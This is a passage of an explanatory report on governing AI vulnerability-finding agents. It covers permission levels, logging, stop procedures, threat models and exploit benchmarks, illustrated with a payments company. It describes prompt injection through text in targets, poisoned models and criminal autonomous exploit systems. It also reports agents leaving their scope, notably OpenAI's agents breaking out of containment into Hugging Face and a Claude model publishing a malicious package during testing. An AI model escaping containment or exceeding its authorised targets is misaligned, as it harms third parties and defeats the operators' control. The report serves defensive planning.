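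A safe harbour is a promise not to prosecute or sue people who do security research in good faith. The closest equivalent in US federal law enforcement is a 2022 Justice Department policy that tells federal prosecutors to decline such cases. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits, and it predates these AI agents. The UK's Computer Misuse Act, as originally passed, contains no defence for good-faith research. Neither the policy nor the act gives AI-assisted research specific protection. New Zealand's NCSC sensibly advises organisations to consider their legal and contractual obligations when they use AI to find flaws, but following this advice doesn't give them a safe harbour.

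Bug bounties authorise some testing, but only what their terms describe, and some restrict automated tools. The payments company's existing agreements with testing firms may be similarly limited, since permission for a named firm's staff to test a network doesn't obviously cover an agent that the company runs itself. The safest course is to get the owner's written permission and have it mention autonomous AI agents.

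### Separate permissions for separate steps

Kale divides what an AI system may do into four levels: observe, analyse, recommend and act. The first two only involve reading, so the main risk is that data leaks. Drafting a patch or identifying an attack route counts as recommending, and running a scanner or querying a live system counts as acting.

This works well for a tool that helps a security team with its daily work, but less well for one that hunts for vulnerabilities. To confirm a flaw, an agent has to run the program and make it fail, which is acting on Kale's scale even if it happens in a container that staff throw away afterwards. A policy that copied the four levels word for word would either forbid the step that weeds out false alarms or put it on a par with attacking a live server. It makes more sense to divide the permissions by what the agent could damage:

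| Permission | What the agent may do | Where | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | Search source code and suggest possible flaws | A copy of the code, with no internet access | Standing approval for named operators |
| Confirm a flaw | Build the program, run it and trigger the suspected flaw | A disposable container | Standing approval, with a time limit for each run |
| Exploit in a copy | Write a working exploit and try to move between machines | An isolated network without live credentials | Separate approval for each test |
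| Touch a live system | Carry out one check whose steps a person has read | The live system, while staff watch | Separate approval for each action |

Penetration-test agreements already cover the last two rows, though they usually leave the tester to judge when a harmless check has become an intrusion. Ordinary AI policies cover none of the rows. A single tool can now go from reading code to attacking a network in one run, without a person deciding that it should.

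Written instructions alone can't be relied on to prevent this. The UK NCSC recommends that instructions set out which actions an agent may take and when it should stop and ask. But it also warns that an agent may interpret them literally or in unexpected ways, and may lose important constraints on a long task. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so a harness often condenses the earlier part of a long session, and a sentence such as "confirm the flaw but do not exploit it" may disappear. The agency suggests repeating critical instructions, and adds, "do not rely on prompting alone." For the payments company, the agent that reads code therefore shouldn't have a connection to the copied network.

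The UK NCSC distinguishes between having people approve each action beforehand, having people watch and intervene if needed, and having no human review. Approving every action is practical for one check on a live payment server, but not for an agent that opens thousands of files, because the approver would soon be clicking yes without reading. For an attack on an isolated copy of a system, it is probably enough for a person to approve the test as a whole and for someone to watch the run.

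The agency also suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments during office hours, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. That gives up some of the benefit of a tool that can run overnight. Dave Chismon, the UK NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and every approval adds to that disadvantage. Waiting for approval is easier to justify for a test that could stop payments than for a search through source code, which is a good reason to require only light approval for the first two rows of the table.

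### Code, findings and logs

Ordinary AI policies are strongest on sensitive data, but they are written as if a person chooses everything the model sees. An agent with access to a code repository may read all of it, including a password that a developer left there years ago. Before the run, staff should therefore search the code for secrets, remove them, and change any password or key they find, since it may already have leaked. If the agent needs to log in somewhere, the UK NCSC suggests using credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. It also suggests that a proxy, a program that relays the agent's traffic, could add the credentials to each request so that the agent never sees them.

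With a hosted model, the code also goes to the provider. Kale recommends asking for a diagram that shows what data leaves the organisation, where the provider processes and stores it, how long the provider keeps it, and who can read it. The diagram should cover more than source code, because logs can contain customer identifiers and a prompt may describe the structure of a network. A payments company should also check whether its contracts with banks restrict where this data can be sent. A self-hosted model avoids most of these questions, but the organisation has to run and protect it.

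The findings are at least as sensitive as the code. A penetration test usually ends in one report with a short list of readers, and the agreement covers how to protect it. An agent can produce findings every day, many with a working exploit attached. A UK government trial found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). If the payments company put its findings into the ticket system that all its developers use, anyone with a developer's login could read a list of ways to break in. *NCSC AI risk assessment 2026* (2026), from Ireland's NCSC, advises organisations to consider insiders as well as outside attackers. A developer about to leave for a competitor would be an insider.

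The policy should require exploits and unpatched findings to be kept in a separate store, and each developer should have access only to the findings in their own code. It should also include a rule for exploits that are no longer needed. A team may want to keep one for a while to check that a later change hasn't brought the flaw back, but a growing collection of old exploits is a risk if customers still run old versions.

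Disclosure is simpler for a penetration test than for an agent that reads a company's code. Most of the test's findings concern the client's own systems, and the client decides whom to tell. The agent will also find flaws in open-source packages and suppliers' products, which put other people at risk too. New Zealand's NCSC expects people to use AI extensively to look for flaws in open-source software, because anyone can read the code. So a company that keeps quiet about a flaw in an open-source package can't assume that nobody else will find it.

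Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so a person should reproduce a flaw before the company reports it. One or two named people should send the reports, and the company should wait a default period, often 90 days, before publishing anything. The waiting period needs an exception for flaws that attackers are already using, because waiting then protects nobody. The disclosure rule also has to fit the provider's terms, since Project Glasswing's first agreements restricted what members could share.

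Human testers keep notes and a client can question them later, but with an agent the company depends on the logs. The UK NCSC wants organisations to keep the agent's transcripts along with records from its environment, such as network traffic and access logs, and to make them impossible to alter where they can. Kale adds that the agent should have no access to where the company stores them. Both kinds of record are necessary because a transcript shows what the agent was trying to do and the network log shows what it reached. The transcript will also contain every exploit the agent wrote, so restricting access to the findings does little good if the whole IT department can read the logs.

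### Stopping a run and renewing approval

A client can phone a human penetration tester and ask them to stop, but an agent can be stopped only if someone at the company has the means to do it. The UK NCSC warns that ending the program may not be enough, and staff may also have to block the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model. They should practise this before the agent has access to anything sensitive. Kale considers a plan inadequate if cutting off the model takes several teams, a support ticket and a meeting.

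Stopping an agent halfway through changing a setting on a live system may leave the system in a state that nobody planned, so Kale wants a plan for undoing each action before a pilot begins. If the agent is working on an isolated copy, the team can delete the machines and start again.

People outside the organisation may be the first to notice that an agent has gone wrong. The UK NCSC encourages organisations to make an agent's activity easy to trace, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up and by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. Anyone whose server receives odd requests then knows whom to contact. Testing firms often give clients their internet addresses in advance for the same purpose, but an agent that strays will reach people who haven't been given them.

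Kale wants one owner to be in charge, because shared responsibility tends to become unclear, while the NCSC accepts named individuals or groups. A single owner is better for deciding whether to keep using a tool, but one person can't always be available to stop a run. Every operator on duty should therefore be able to stop the agent without asking anyone, and only the owner should be able to allow it to restart.

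Approvals also have to expire. A penetration-test agreement has an end date, but an ordinary AI policy tends to approve a product by name, and the provider may replace the underlying model without changing the name. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK NCSC advises organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy still suits their tolerance for risk. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that, by December, the agency considered any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

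Scheduled reviews alone won't catch every change. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months, so an annual review could have missed more than one model. Adding a tool to the harness or moving to an access tier with fewer refusals can matter as much as a new model. After any of these changes, the organisation should suspend approval until the team has repeated its tests. If every minor update required a full review, people would be tempted to skip it, so the policy could require a short set of checks on scope and containment after small changes and a longer set for a new model.

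### Four clauses for the payments company

The payments company could start with the following clauses and attach them to its penetration-testing policy:

1. Only the operators named in the annex may start an agent, and the agent must use its own account. It may work on code the company owns, on copies of the open-source packages in the company's products, and on the isolated copy of the network. Any other target requires written permission from its owner that mentions autonomous AI agents. If operators cannot tell who owns a system, they must treat it as forbidden.

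2. Operators may let an agent read code and confirm flaws in a disposable container without further approval. The head of security must approve each test on the copied network. Before each test, the head of infrastructure must confirm in writing that the copy contains no live credentials and cannot reach outside addresses. No agent may act on a live system.

3. Operators must keep unpatched findings, exploits and agent logs in the restricted store. The agent must have no means of changing its own logs. Only the head of security or the deputy may send a finding to a supplier or an open-source project, and only after a member of staff has reproduced it. Operators must delete an exploit within 30 days of the fix unless the head of security records a reason to keep it.

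4. Any operator may stop a run, and must do so if the agent leaves its permitted targets. The team must be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model within five minutes, and must practise this every month. A new model, tool, access tier or type of target suspends approval until the team has repeated the required tests.

The second clause is stricter than the table, which would allow an agent to carry out an approved check on a live system. A company that moves other people's money can reasonably leave that to a human tester until it has experience with the agent. The clause also has the head of infrastructure certify that the test is safe, because in a small security team the person who wants to run the test might otherwise be the one who certifies it. The five minutes and the 30 days are guesses. If the monthly drill takes twenty minutes, the company should find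 out why before it runs another test.

These clauses also apply to the self-hosted model that the company keeps for emergencies. The company would be wise to approve emergency use in advance, with its own operators and data limits, so that nobody has to choose between following the policy and responding quickly during a break-in.

### If staff ignore the policy

Staff may ignore these policies. The UK NCSC has warned about the use of AI tools without approval, according to SC Media UK's *UK's NCSC warns of security risks from unapproved AI tools*. Policies for vulnerability-finding agents are only months old, and good figures on how well security staff follow them are hard to find. Surveys of office workers who paste documents into chatbots may be a poor guide, because security staff know the risks better but also have more powerful accounts and a professional habit of testing whether things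 work.

The payments company should rely on obedience as little as possible. Kale argues that a policy system outside the model should control what the model may do, and the UK NCSC recommends blocking network access by default and allowing only the connections a task needs. The company can enforce much of its policy this way. It can deny the agent's account permission to log in to live systems, give the copied network no route out, and configure the harness not to start if the model's version differs from the approved one. An employee in a hurry would then have to disable a control to break the policy, which is harder to do by accident and easier to notice.

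Technical limits have gaps too. The UK NCSC warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, and it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. A block on the company's test network also will not stop an engineer from copying the source code to a personal laptop and running an open-weight model there. The company can limit who may download the whole repository and set an alert for unusual copying, but a determined employee with legitimate access will probably still be able to copy the code.

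Some rules also require judgement, such as deciding whether a supplier's permission covers a particular server or whether a flaw is urgent enough to report early. *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, recommends training staff for their roles, using AI-related scenarios they may meet in their daily work. A useful exercise for the payments company's operators would involve an agent that reports excellent progress while the network log shows a connection to an address nobody recognises.

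## Threat models for the attacker's tool and for the organisation's own

The payments company's four clauses limit what its own agent may do, but a threat model also has to cover criminals who run their own agents. The two threats call for different controls, and these can conflict. Defending against criminals means finding and fixing flaws quickly, which is a reason to give the company's agent more access, even though reducing the risk from that agent means giving it less. If both threats are listed under one heading such as "AI threats", fear of criminals can easily become an excuse for loosening the limits on the company's agent.

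### When outsiders have the tool

Many security routines depend on unwritten assumptions. Organisations that patch monthly assume that attackers need time to turn a newly announced flaw into an attack. Those with small security teams assume that skilled attackers are scarce and that each follows one line of attack at a time. Those that rank flaws one by one assume that a minor flaw is harmless by itself.

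The assumption about time has the most evidence against it. Anyone who compares the code before and after a patch can see where the flaw was, and criminals have now automated the comparison. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one such system, exploit_agent, which the group's analysts had found on an exposed server. According to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026), the system continuously compared popular web applications before and after each patch, drafted an exploit for any likely flaw and ran it without waiting for a person. It could use several commercial models as well as models on the operator's own machines, so it probably would have kept working if one provider had closed the operator's account. Two months earlier, the same analysts had not seen any fully autonomous attack system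 used against real targets.

The analysts think attackers may get more from recently patched flaws than from looking for zero-days, because a patch narrows the search to a small amount of code. This is consistent with an older experiment that Siddik cites, in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of recently disclosed critical flaws when it had their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. Current models do much better without a description, but having one still saves them work.

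Two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers show how little time defenders may have. Attackers were exploiting them in late August, before the flaws were public. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits that models had helped to write. At one organisation, Riley reports, the intruders gained administrator rights over the whole Windows network within minutes, far too quickly for a team that reads its alerts the next morning to stop them.

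There is less evidence on the scarcity of skill. CyberInsider reports that one criminal used a group of cooperating agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. Other attackers have adapted open-source penetration-testing agents. Google's analysts saw one, CAIRN, in an intrusion at a US aerospace organisation, and another, based on PentAGI, scanning organisations across Asia. In May the analysts had reported the first zero-day exploit they believed criminals had developed with AI, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

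None of these reports establishes how skilled the attackers were. The exploit_agent server also held scripts for removing other attackers' backdoors, which doesn't suggest a beginner. The cases show that capable criminals get more done with AI tools. Novices can plausibly now do the same, since Anthropic's untrained engineers obtained an exploit overnight, but those engineers had a restricted model and expert colleagues nearby.

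The other two assumptions both proved wrong in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI said that organisations' threat models should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds linearly, or is limited by how much a few people can attend to. Its agents had pursued several approaches at once, left each other notes, and built on one another's discoveries.

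They also combined weaknesses that look tolerable on their own. A forgotten password in a public dataset, an account with slightly too many permissions and a modest software flaw might each sit near the bottom of a repair list for months. Together they can form a route to a production system, which the team will miss if it scores each weakness separately.

That lesson rests on one incident, which involved an unreleased research model with its safeguards off. OpenAI calls similar attacks by criminals a credible near-term threat, but that is a forecast. That forecast has become more plausible since August, because by November two of OpenAI's released models met its own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

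Google's finding has limits too. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. The server held victims' data, but it also held tools for guessing passwords, so the autonomous exploits may not account for all of that data. Some AI-written exploits failed, and the agents left recognisable traces. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told reporters that most attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale, which is another reason to put patching first.

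### The company's own agent as an insider

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed treating an organisation's own models like insiders, meaning people who already have legitimate access (*Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, 2026). He observes that engineers could trace a traditional program's behaviour to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's output to particular training data or settings inside the model. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. Treating a model as an insider doesn't require assuming it is malicious, since a capable insider can also make a mistake or come under somebody else's control.

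Companies already know how to limit insiders by giving each one an identity, restricting privileges, logging activity and setting boundaries. Nadella adds that a provider's assurances don't relieve the customer of responsibility. Like Kale, he wants the controls to sit outside the model, citing a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. A second model can help check the first, but he warns that a company relying on this may end up with one opaque system monitoring another. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, counts seven rules in the essay and quotes the slogan "Trust the model the least". Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* also lists independent audits and disclosure of failures among the measures.

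Nadella argues from experience with other systems and presents no test. Microsoft also sells software that manages identities and permissions, so the advice suits its business. His argument for limiting access is still persuasive, because the case for giving an agent an account with few permissions doesn't depend on knowing why it might misbehave.

The analogy works less well for detection. A security team spots a rogue employee partly because most employees don't scan the network or try other people's passwords. A vulnerability-finding agent may do both all day with permission. When a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged network scanning in June, responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run need not be stopped. The payments company should therefore decide in advance what behaviour would be abnormal even for this agent. For example, a connection to an unlisted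 address is a better sign of a problem than an attempted exploit.

Unlike an agent, a human insider may have a motive to misuse the company's tool. An operator could aim it at a competitor or take exploits to their next job. T Y and Nath (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that an authorised command and an unauthorised one can be almost identical, so the model's refusals offer little protection. Siddik cites a study in which researchers could induce agents to treat a request as legitimate security testing. An employee whose job is security testing can readily give that explanation, and an access tier with fewer refusals makes misuse even easier. Blocking addresses and having a colleague read the logs are more useful against insiders than relying on the model's judgement.

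### Hostile text in the target

An agent reads whatever its target contains, including code comments, log entries, web pages and server responses. In a prompt injection attack, someone who controls any of this text writes instructions in it. The model also receives its real instructions as text, so it may obey the planted ones by mistake.

T Y and Nath regard attacks through the material an agent reads as the most realistic threat to penetration-testing agents in use. A security agent is more likely than an office assistant to encounter hostile text because it deliberately examines systems that somebody else may already have broken into. If the agent can only read code, hostile text might cause it to skip a file or dismiss a real flaw as a false alarm. If it also has credentials and a network connection, the text might make it attack another target or leak what it has found.

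T Y and Nath explain that the usual filters are designed for short conversations in which a person is supervising, the input comes from a trusted source and the output is only text. A penetration-testing agent meets none of these conditions, because it works through many steps by itself, on input that an adversary may control, and its output becomes commands.

Measured success rates for injection vary widely. In InjecAgent, a benchmark Siddik lists, hostile text compromised a GPT-4 agent in about 24% of 1,054 cases. In another study, GhostWriter, attackers got hostile text into an agent's stored memory 98% of the time, and the text led to a harmful action 60% of the time. Siddik warns against merging such figures, because the agents, the defences and the definition of success all differ. The figures are good evidence that injection works, but the payments company can't use them to predict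 how often it would work on its own agent, because they come from benchmarks and GPT-4 is several generations old.

### Stolen access, suppliers and an agent that strays

A thief can profit from a company's AI account without touching its code. Matthews reports that Google found some criminals stealing and reselling access to paid AI services, and others breaking into companies' cloud accounts to run AI systems there. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and the worst cases reached $1 million in total. An account approved for exploit development would presumably sell for more than an ordinary one. The thief's activity would also appear under the victim's name, so the provider might suspend the company during an investigation.

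The two threat models are connected because an attacker could steal the findings of the organisation's own tool. A criminal's agent normally has to discover a flaw and work out an exploit, but the organisation's stored findings may already contain both.

The company can't fully inspect the routes of attack that come through its suppliers, who include the model's provider, the maker of the harness, and whoever writes the plugins and software packages that the harness loads. The Next Web reports that attackers have already targeted the supply chain for AI software. Siddik cites a study of 1,070 malicious add-ons for agents, which got past defences at rates of 11.6% to 33.5%. A supplier could also pass on a problem unknowingly. T Y and Nath cite experiments in which poisoned training data left hidden behaviour in a model that later safety training did not remove, and a customer is unlikely to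 detect such behaviour.

Security tools can be unusually exposed to hostile software because they are designed to open it. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes how a Claude model, during one of Anthropic's tests, published a malicious package that a security company's scanner then installed.

An agent can also leave its scope without an attacker steering it. OpenAI attributes its incident to a combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. When the intended tools didn't work, the agents looked for unintended ones and broke through the boundary from inside. In Anthropic's cases, the agents were told that there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open, so there was no boundary to break through.

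McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, writes that "authorising a model to attack a target does not bound where it goes." A faulty exercise makes the model more likely to stray beyond the target. For example, if someone at the payments company asks the agent to reach a database that is accidentally switched off, the agent may look for it elsewhere.

### Two ways to sort the threats

T Y and Nath's taxonomy, published in September 2026, has two axes. The first covers attacks on the underlying model, to which any product built on that model is also exposed. They group these attacks by whether they happen during the original training (category A), during later fine-tuning (B), or while the model is in use (C, which includes prompt injection). The second covers weaknesses that appear only when a developer turns the model into an agent. These arise in the agent's memory and reference documents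 (D), communication between agents (E), and the agent's tools (F).

The taxonomy is a list of six categories in two groups, and some attacks fall into several categories. The word "axes" is slightly misleading, because an attack doesn't have a position on both. The taxonomy is useful for deciding who has to act. A customer can do almost nothing about category A except choose a provider carefully, but can remove category E by running a single agent.

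Siddik's review, from July 2026, has five classes:

- long chains of offensive actions
- goals that conflict with the boundaries of the sandbox
- movement through suppliers and stolen credentials
- the ability to keep an operation going from one temporary machine to another
- speed and scale, which can make any of the others worse

The two taxonomies differ mainly in what they treat as the danger. T Y and Nath ask how an adversary could corrupt the agent, so an agent that strays by itself does not fit naturally into any of their six categories. Siddik asks what a capable agent could do to the systems around it, and gives straying its own class. His review also treats the test environment as part of the threat model, as the payments company should do with its copied network. However, he cites both attacks on agents and attacks by agents as evidence for his class of offensive chains, so a company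 using that class would have to separate the two before choosing controls.

Both taxonomies rely more on argument than on measurement. T Y and Nath rated 20 penetration-testing frameworks against their categories and gave 15 of them "high" exposure to attacks while the model is in use. They based the ratings on published descriptions of the designs and did not attack any of the frameworks, so a "high" rating means that a route for attack exists and the developers reported no specific defence. Most of the listed frameworks use older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

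Siddik draws on more measurements, but they support some classes better than others. Benchmarks support the class on offensive chains, while the class on sustained operations relies largely on Hugging Face's own account of its intrusion. On speed, he found no common measure for attackers and defenders. One person selected and classified the sources, and only 12 of the 99 had been peer reviewed. The classes are useful for prompting discussion, but a company shouldn't use them as a ranking.

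Neither gives much weight to the delay before an attack takes effect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats this as a separate dimension, because hostile text can enter an agent's memory in one session and take effect weeks later in another. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the agent under attack and by the delay, and found no benchmark that tests these slow attacks. Chu also argues that a control on one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another, so a filter on prompts would miss a tampered tool. The payments company could avoid many of the slow attacks by wiping the agent's memory after every run. The agent would then have to relearn the code each time, which costs money but is probably worth it at first.

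### A threat model for the payments company

The company starts by listing what it has to protect. The live payment system and the credentials for its partner banks come first, because an intruder who controlled them could move money. The unpatched findings and exploits, the source code, the agent's logs and the AI account come next. The copied network is also on the list because it shows how the live one works, even though it contains no customer data.

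The company then lists the actors that could cause harm. Criminals may attack with their own agents. An operator may misuse the company's agent, and a stranger may write text that the agent reads, for instance in an open-source package. A supplier may pass on a compromised component. The list also includes the agent itself, as Nadella recommends, because it can cause harm even if nobody means to harm the company.

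The third step is to trace how each actor could reach an asset, and the fourth is to set the existing controls against each path. Most of the controls over the agent come from the four clauses. Suppose that the company also installs patches once a month and hires penetration testers once a year. Whatever the controls leave open is the remaining risk:

| Path | Existing controls | Remaining risk |
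|---|---|---|
| A criminal's agent exploits a flaw after its maker publishes a patch | Monthly patching | Weeks of exposure to exploits that may appear within a day |
| A criminal's agent combines several minor flaws | Severity ranking; yearly penetration test | Nobody looks for combinations between tests |
| An operator misuses the company's agent | Named operators; separate agent account; logs the agent can't change | The operator copies findings or code and leaves with them |
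| Text in a package steers the agent | No internet access while it reads code; staff reproduce a flaw before reporting it | The agent overlooks a real flaw, and staff have nothing to reproduce |
| A thief takes the findings or the AI account | Restricted store; strong sign-in | The provider may hold copies; a stolen account may run for hours |
| A supplier's component is malicious | Disposable containers; check on the model's version | The component may be part of the harness, outside the container |
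| The agent leaves the copied network | No live credentials; no outside route; five-minute cut-off | An unknown flaw opens a route while nobody is watching |

The first two paths in the table don't involve the company's agent, so full compliance with the acceptable use policy's four clauses would still leave them open. The company needs a faster process for urgent patches on systems that outsiders can reach. It should also have the agent look for routes that combine minor flaws when it tests the copied network. Finding these routes is a reason for the company to accept some of the risk in the last row.

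The policy requires a person to reproduce each finding, which catches false alarms but not flaws that hostile text has caused the agent to leave out. A second run with a different model would make it harder for one piece of text to hide a flaw. Staff could also plant a few known flaws and check whether the agent reports them.

For the supplier row, the team should check the whole harness, because checking only the model's version would miss a change to a plugin. The team should approve a fixed version of every component. It should also copy software packages into the test network beforehand instead of connecting the agent to a server that fetches them, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through such a server.

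The remaining risk from a dishonest operator is larger for the company's self-hosted emergency model, because no provider monitors it. A colleague should review its logs after every use.

### Whether security fundamentals are enough

McKerchar thinks familiar defences still determine whether an attack succeeds. He points out that in Anthropic's incidents the models got in through weak passwords, services that required no login, and reused credentials, and needed no zero-day. He concludes that the controls that stop a human attacker also stop an agent. Hultquist's remark about known, unfixed issues supports this conclusion.

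But an attack that succeeds through a basic mistake doesn't show whether the attacker could have beaten stronger defences. OpenAI's incident is a harder test of McKerchar's case because the agents used previously unknown flaws. Many workloads did share one credential, a basic failing that supports McKerchar's case. OpenAI needed to correct this, but doing so wasn't enough. It removed the credential from new workloads in early July, and within days agents got out through a different unknown flaw.

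OpenAI reached a similar view of its own defences. It considers limited privileges, separated networks and strong authentication as important as ever, but advises organisations never to trust a single control completely. It wants several independent controls for each purpose, and agents that continually test those controls, because a small configuration change can stop one working without anybody noticing.

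Faster attacks also leave less time for the familiar defences to work. Patching could not have saved the first PaperCut victims, who were attacked before disclosure, though a separated network might have limited the damage. For organisations hit by the later campaign, patching within two days might have been enough where monthly patching was not. McKerchar largely accepts this and advises companies to rehearse a response that runs at machine speed. The payments company can keep its existing list of defences but needs to carry them out faster.

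Hostile text is a more serious exception. Access controls can stop a misled agent from reaching the bank credentials, but not from drawing the wrong conclusion about code it has permission to read. The organisation therefore also needs to check the agent's conclusions, and decades of work on passwords and networks offer less help with that.

### What the company cannot estimate

Risk registers often multiply the likelihood of an event by its cost. The payments company could estimate some costs, but it has no sound basis for estimating the likelihoods. Google knows about the attackers whose servers or traces it found, but it has published no count of successful attacks. Staff misuse may never become public. Siddik states that the incident records give neither a frequency nor a probability of escape.

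Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 in which a model might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. That rate may mislead the payments company, because its tasks, models and network settings are different, and repeating one faulty set-up could produce a much higher rate.

The company can still compare how many things would have to go wrong on each path. To do serious harm from the copied network, the agent would have to find a way out, reach something valuable and go unnoticed for long enough. A criminal could exploit a flaw in a public payment server simply because the company, keeping to its monthly patching schedule, had not yet installed the available patch. The company should therefore change that schedule before it gives the agent a network to attack.

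## Controlled tests of capability and of staying in scope

Controlled tests can show how agents behave under known conditions, although the payments company can't use them to work out how likely its own agent is to leave the copied network. The tester chooses the target, the instructions and the time limit, and can change one of them and run the test again. Some tests measure a tool's capability, while others measure how it behaves when its task is hard, including whether it stays within its scope. A good result on one kind of test is little evidence of a good result on the other, and an agent that is better at breaking into systems also has more ways to leave its scope when it gets stuck.

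OpenAI made a similar distinction when it planned the safeguards for Astra, treating malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate risks. Most published scores measure capability. Siddik points out that a benchmark score, a model's result on a standard set of tasks, gives no information about the containment around the model.

### From practice exercises to real software

The simplest capability test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Scoring is easy because the player either submits the right string or doesn't. Anthropic started its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such exercises, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). But exercise writers usually plant the flaws in fairly small programs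 and make sure that a solution exists, which isn't guaranteed in real software.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that uses real flaws instead. Of its 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 from Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 from the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has two hours to write an exploit that runs code on a separate target without permission.

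The target holds a freshly generated flag that the agent can reach only with a working exploit. To pass, the agent must capture the flag using the assigned flaw. Old software often has several flaws, and the agent may have used an easier one, so a second AI agent reads the record of the run and judges whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. The researchers checked two such judges against their own verdicts on 58 runs. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56.

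For the main results, the researchers turned off standard defences, such as randomising where a program keeps its data in memory. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on:

| Model | Captured the flag | Used the assigned flaw | Succeeded again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
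| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

The best model thus solved about 17% of the tasks with the defences off, and the defences stopped most of its exploits. Newer models don't always score higher. Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6, and its run records show that it often decided early that a flaw was impossible to exploit and gave up.

The difference between the first two columns is the number of flags each model captured through a flaw other than the assigned one, which was 69 for Mythos Preview and 90 for GPT-5.5. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it abandoned the assigned flaw as a dead end and searched the program for a completely new way in. Wang and colleagues regard this as a sign of capability, and it did no harm in their test. On a company network, the same behavior could lead an agent to a system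 that belongs to someone else.

The scores also depend on how long the agent may work. When the researchers extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well beyond two hours. Each model had one attempt per task, and the researchers had no proof that every flaw was exploitable. Across all runs, including the longer ones, agents solved 239 different tasks.

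Those results are from the spring, and by August OpenAI had seen 700 of the 898 tasks solved at least once. This isn't directly comparable with 239, because OpenAI counted many attempts and let some models reason for far longer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that another benchmark, ExploitBench, covers exploits that would let a malicious website take over a visitor's browser. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 100% on it, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a later model is better.

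### An attack on a whole network

ExploitGym covers one step of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests longer sequences on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that its experts build. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to finish the attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI records how many steps each attempt completes, so a model gets some credit for an unfinished attack.

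AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results from May. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Epoch AI reported that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could take over the network consistently by July. The newer range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into is harder.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish the attack, but they give only a rough idea of how often it does. At 95% confidence, six successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%, and three in ten with a rate between about 7% and 65%. These ranges overlap so much that the May results don't establish which model was better.

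The 32-step range also lacks human defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts, at least some of which a real intruder would face. According to The Decoder, the test also can't show whether a model that fails lacked the security skill or lost track of a long plan. This could matter to the payments company, because a harness that keeps better notes might stop the model from losing track without any change to the model itself.

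AISI also uses shorter exercises, which it ranks by how long a human expert would need. In February it estimated that the length of tasks leading models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, to keep results comparable over the years. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises every time, even with this limit. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks that models would probably do better with more. A score under a low token limit can therefore seriously understate what a customer or an attacker could achieve by paying for longer runs.

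Results also depend on the version of the model, even when the product name stays the same. When AISI tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview before its release, no model had finished the institute's other range, Cooling Tower. The newer version finished it in three of ten attempts.

### Why testers turn safeguards off

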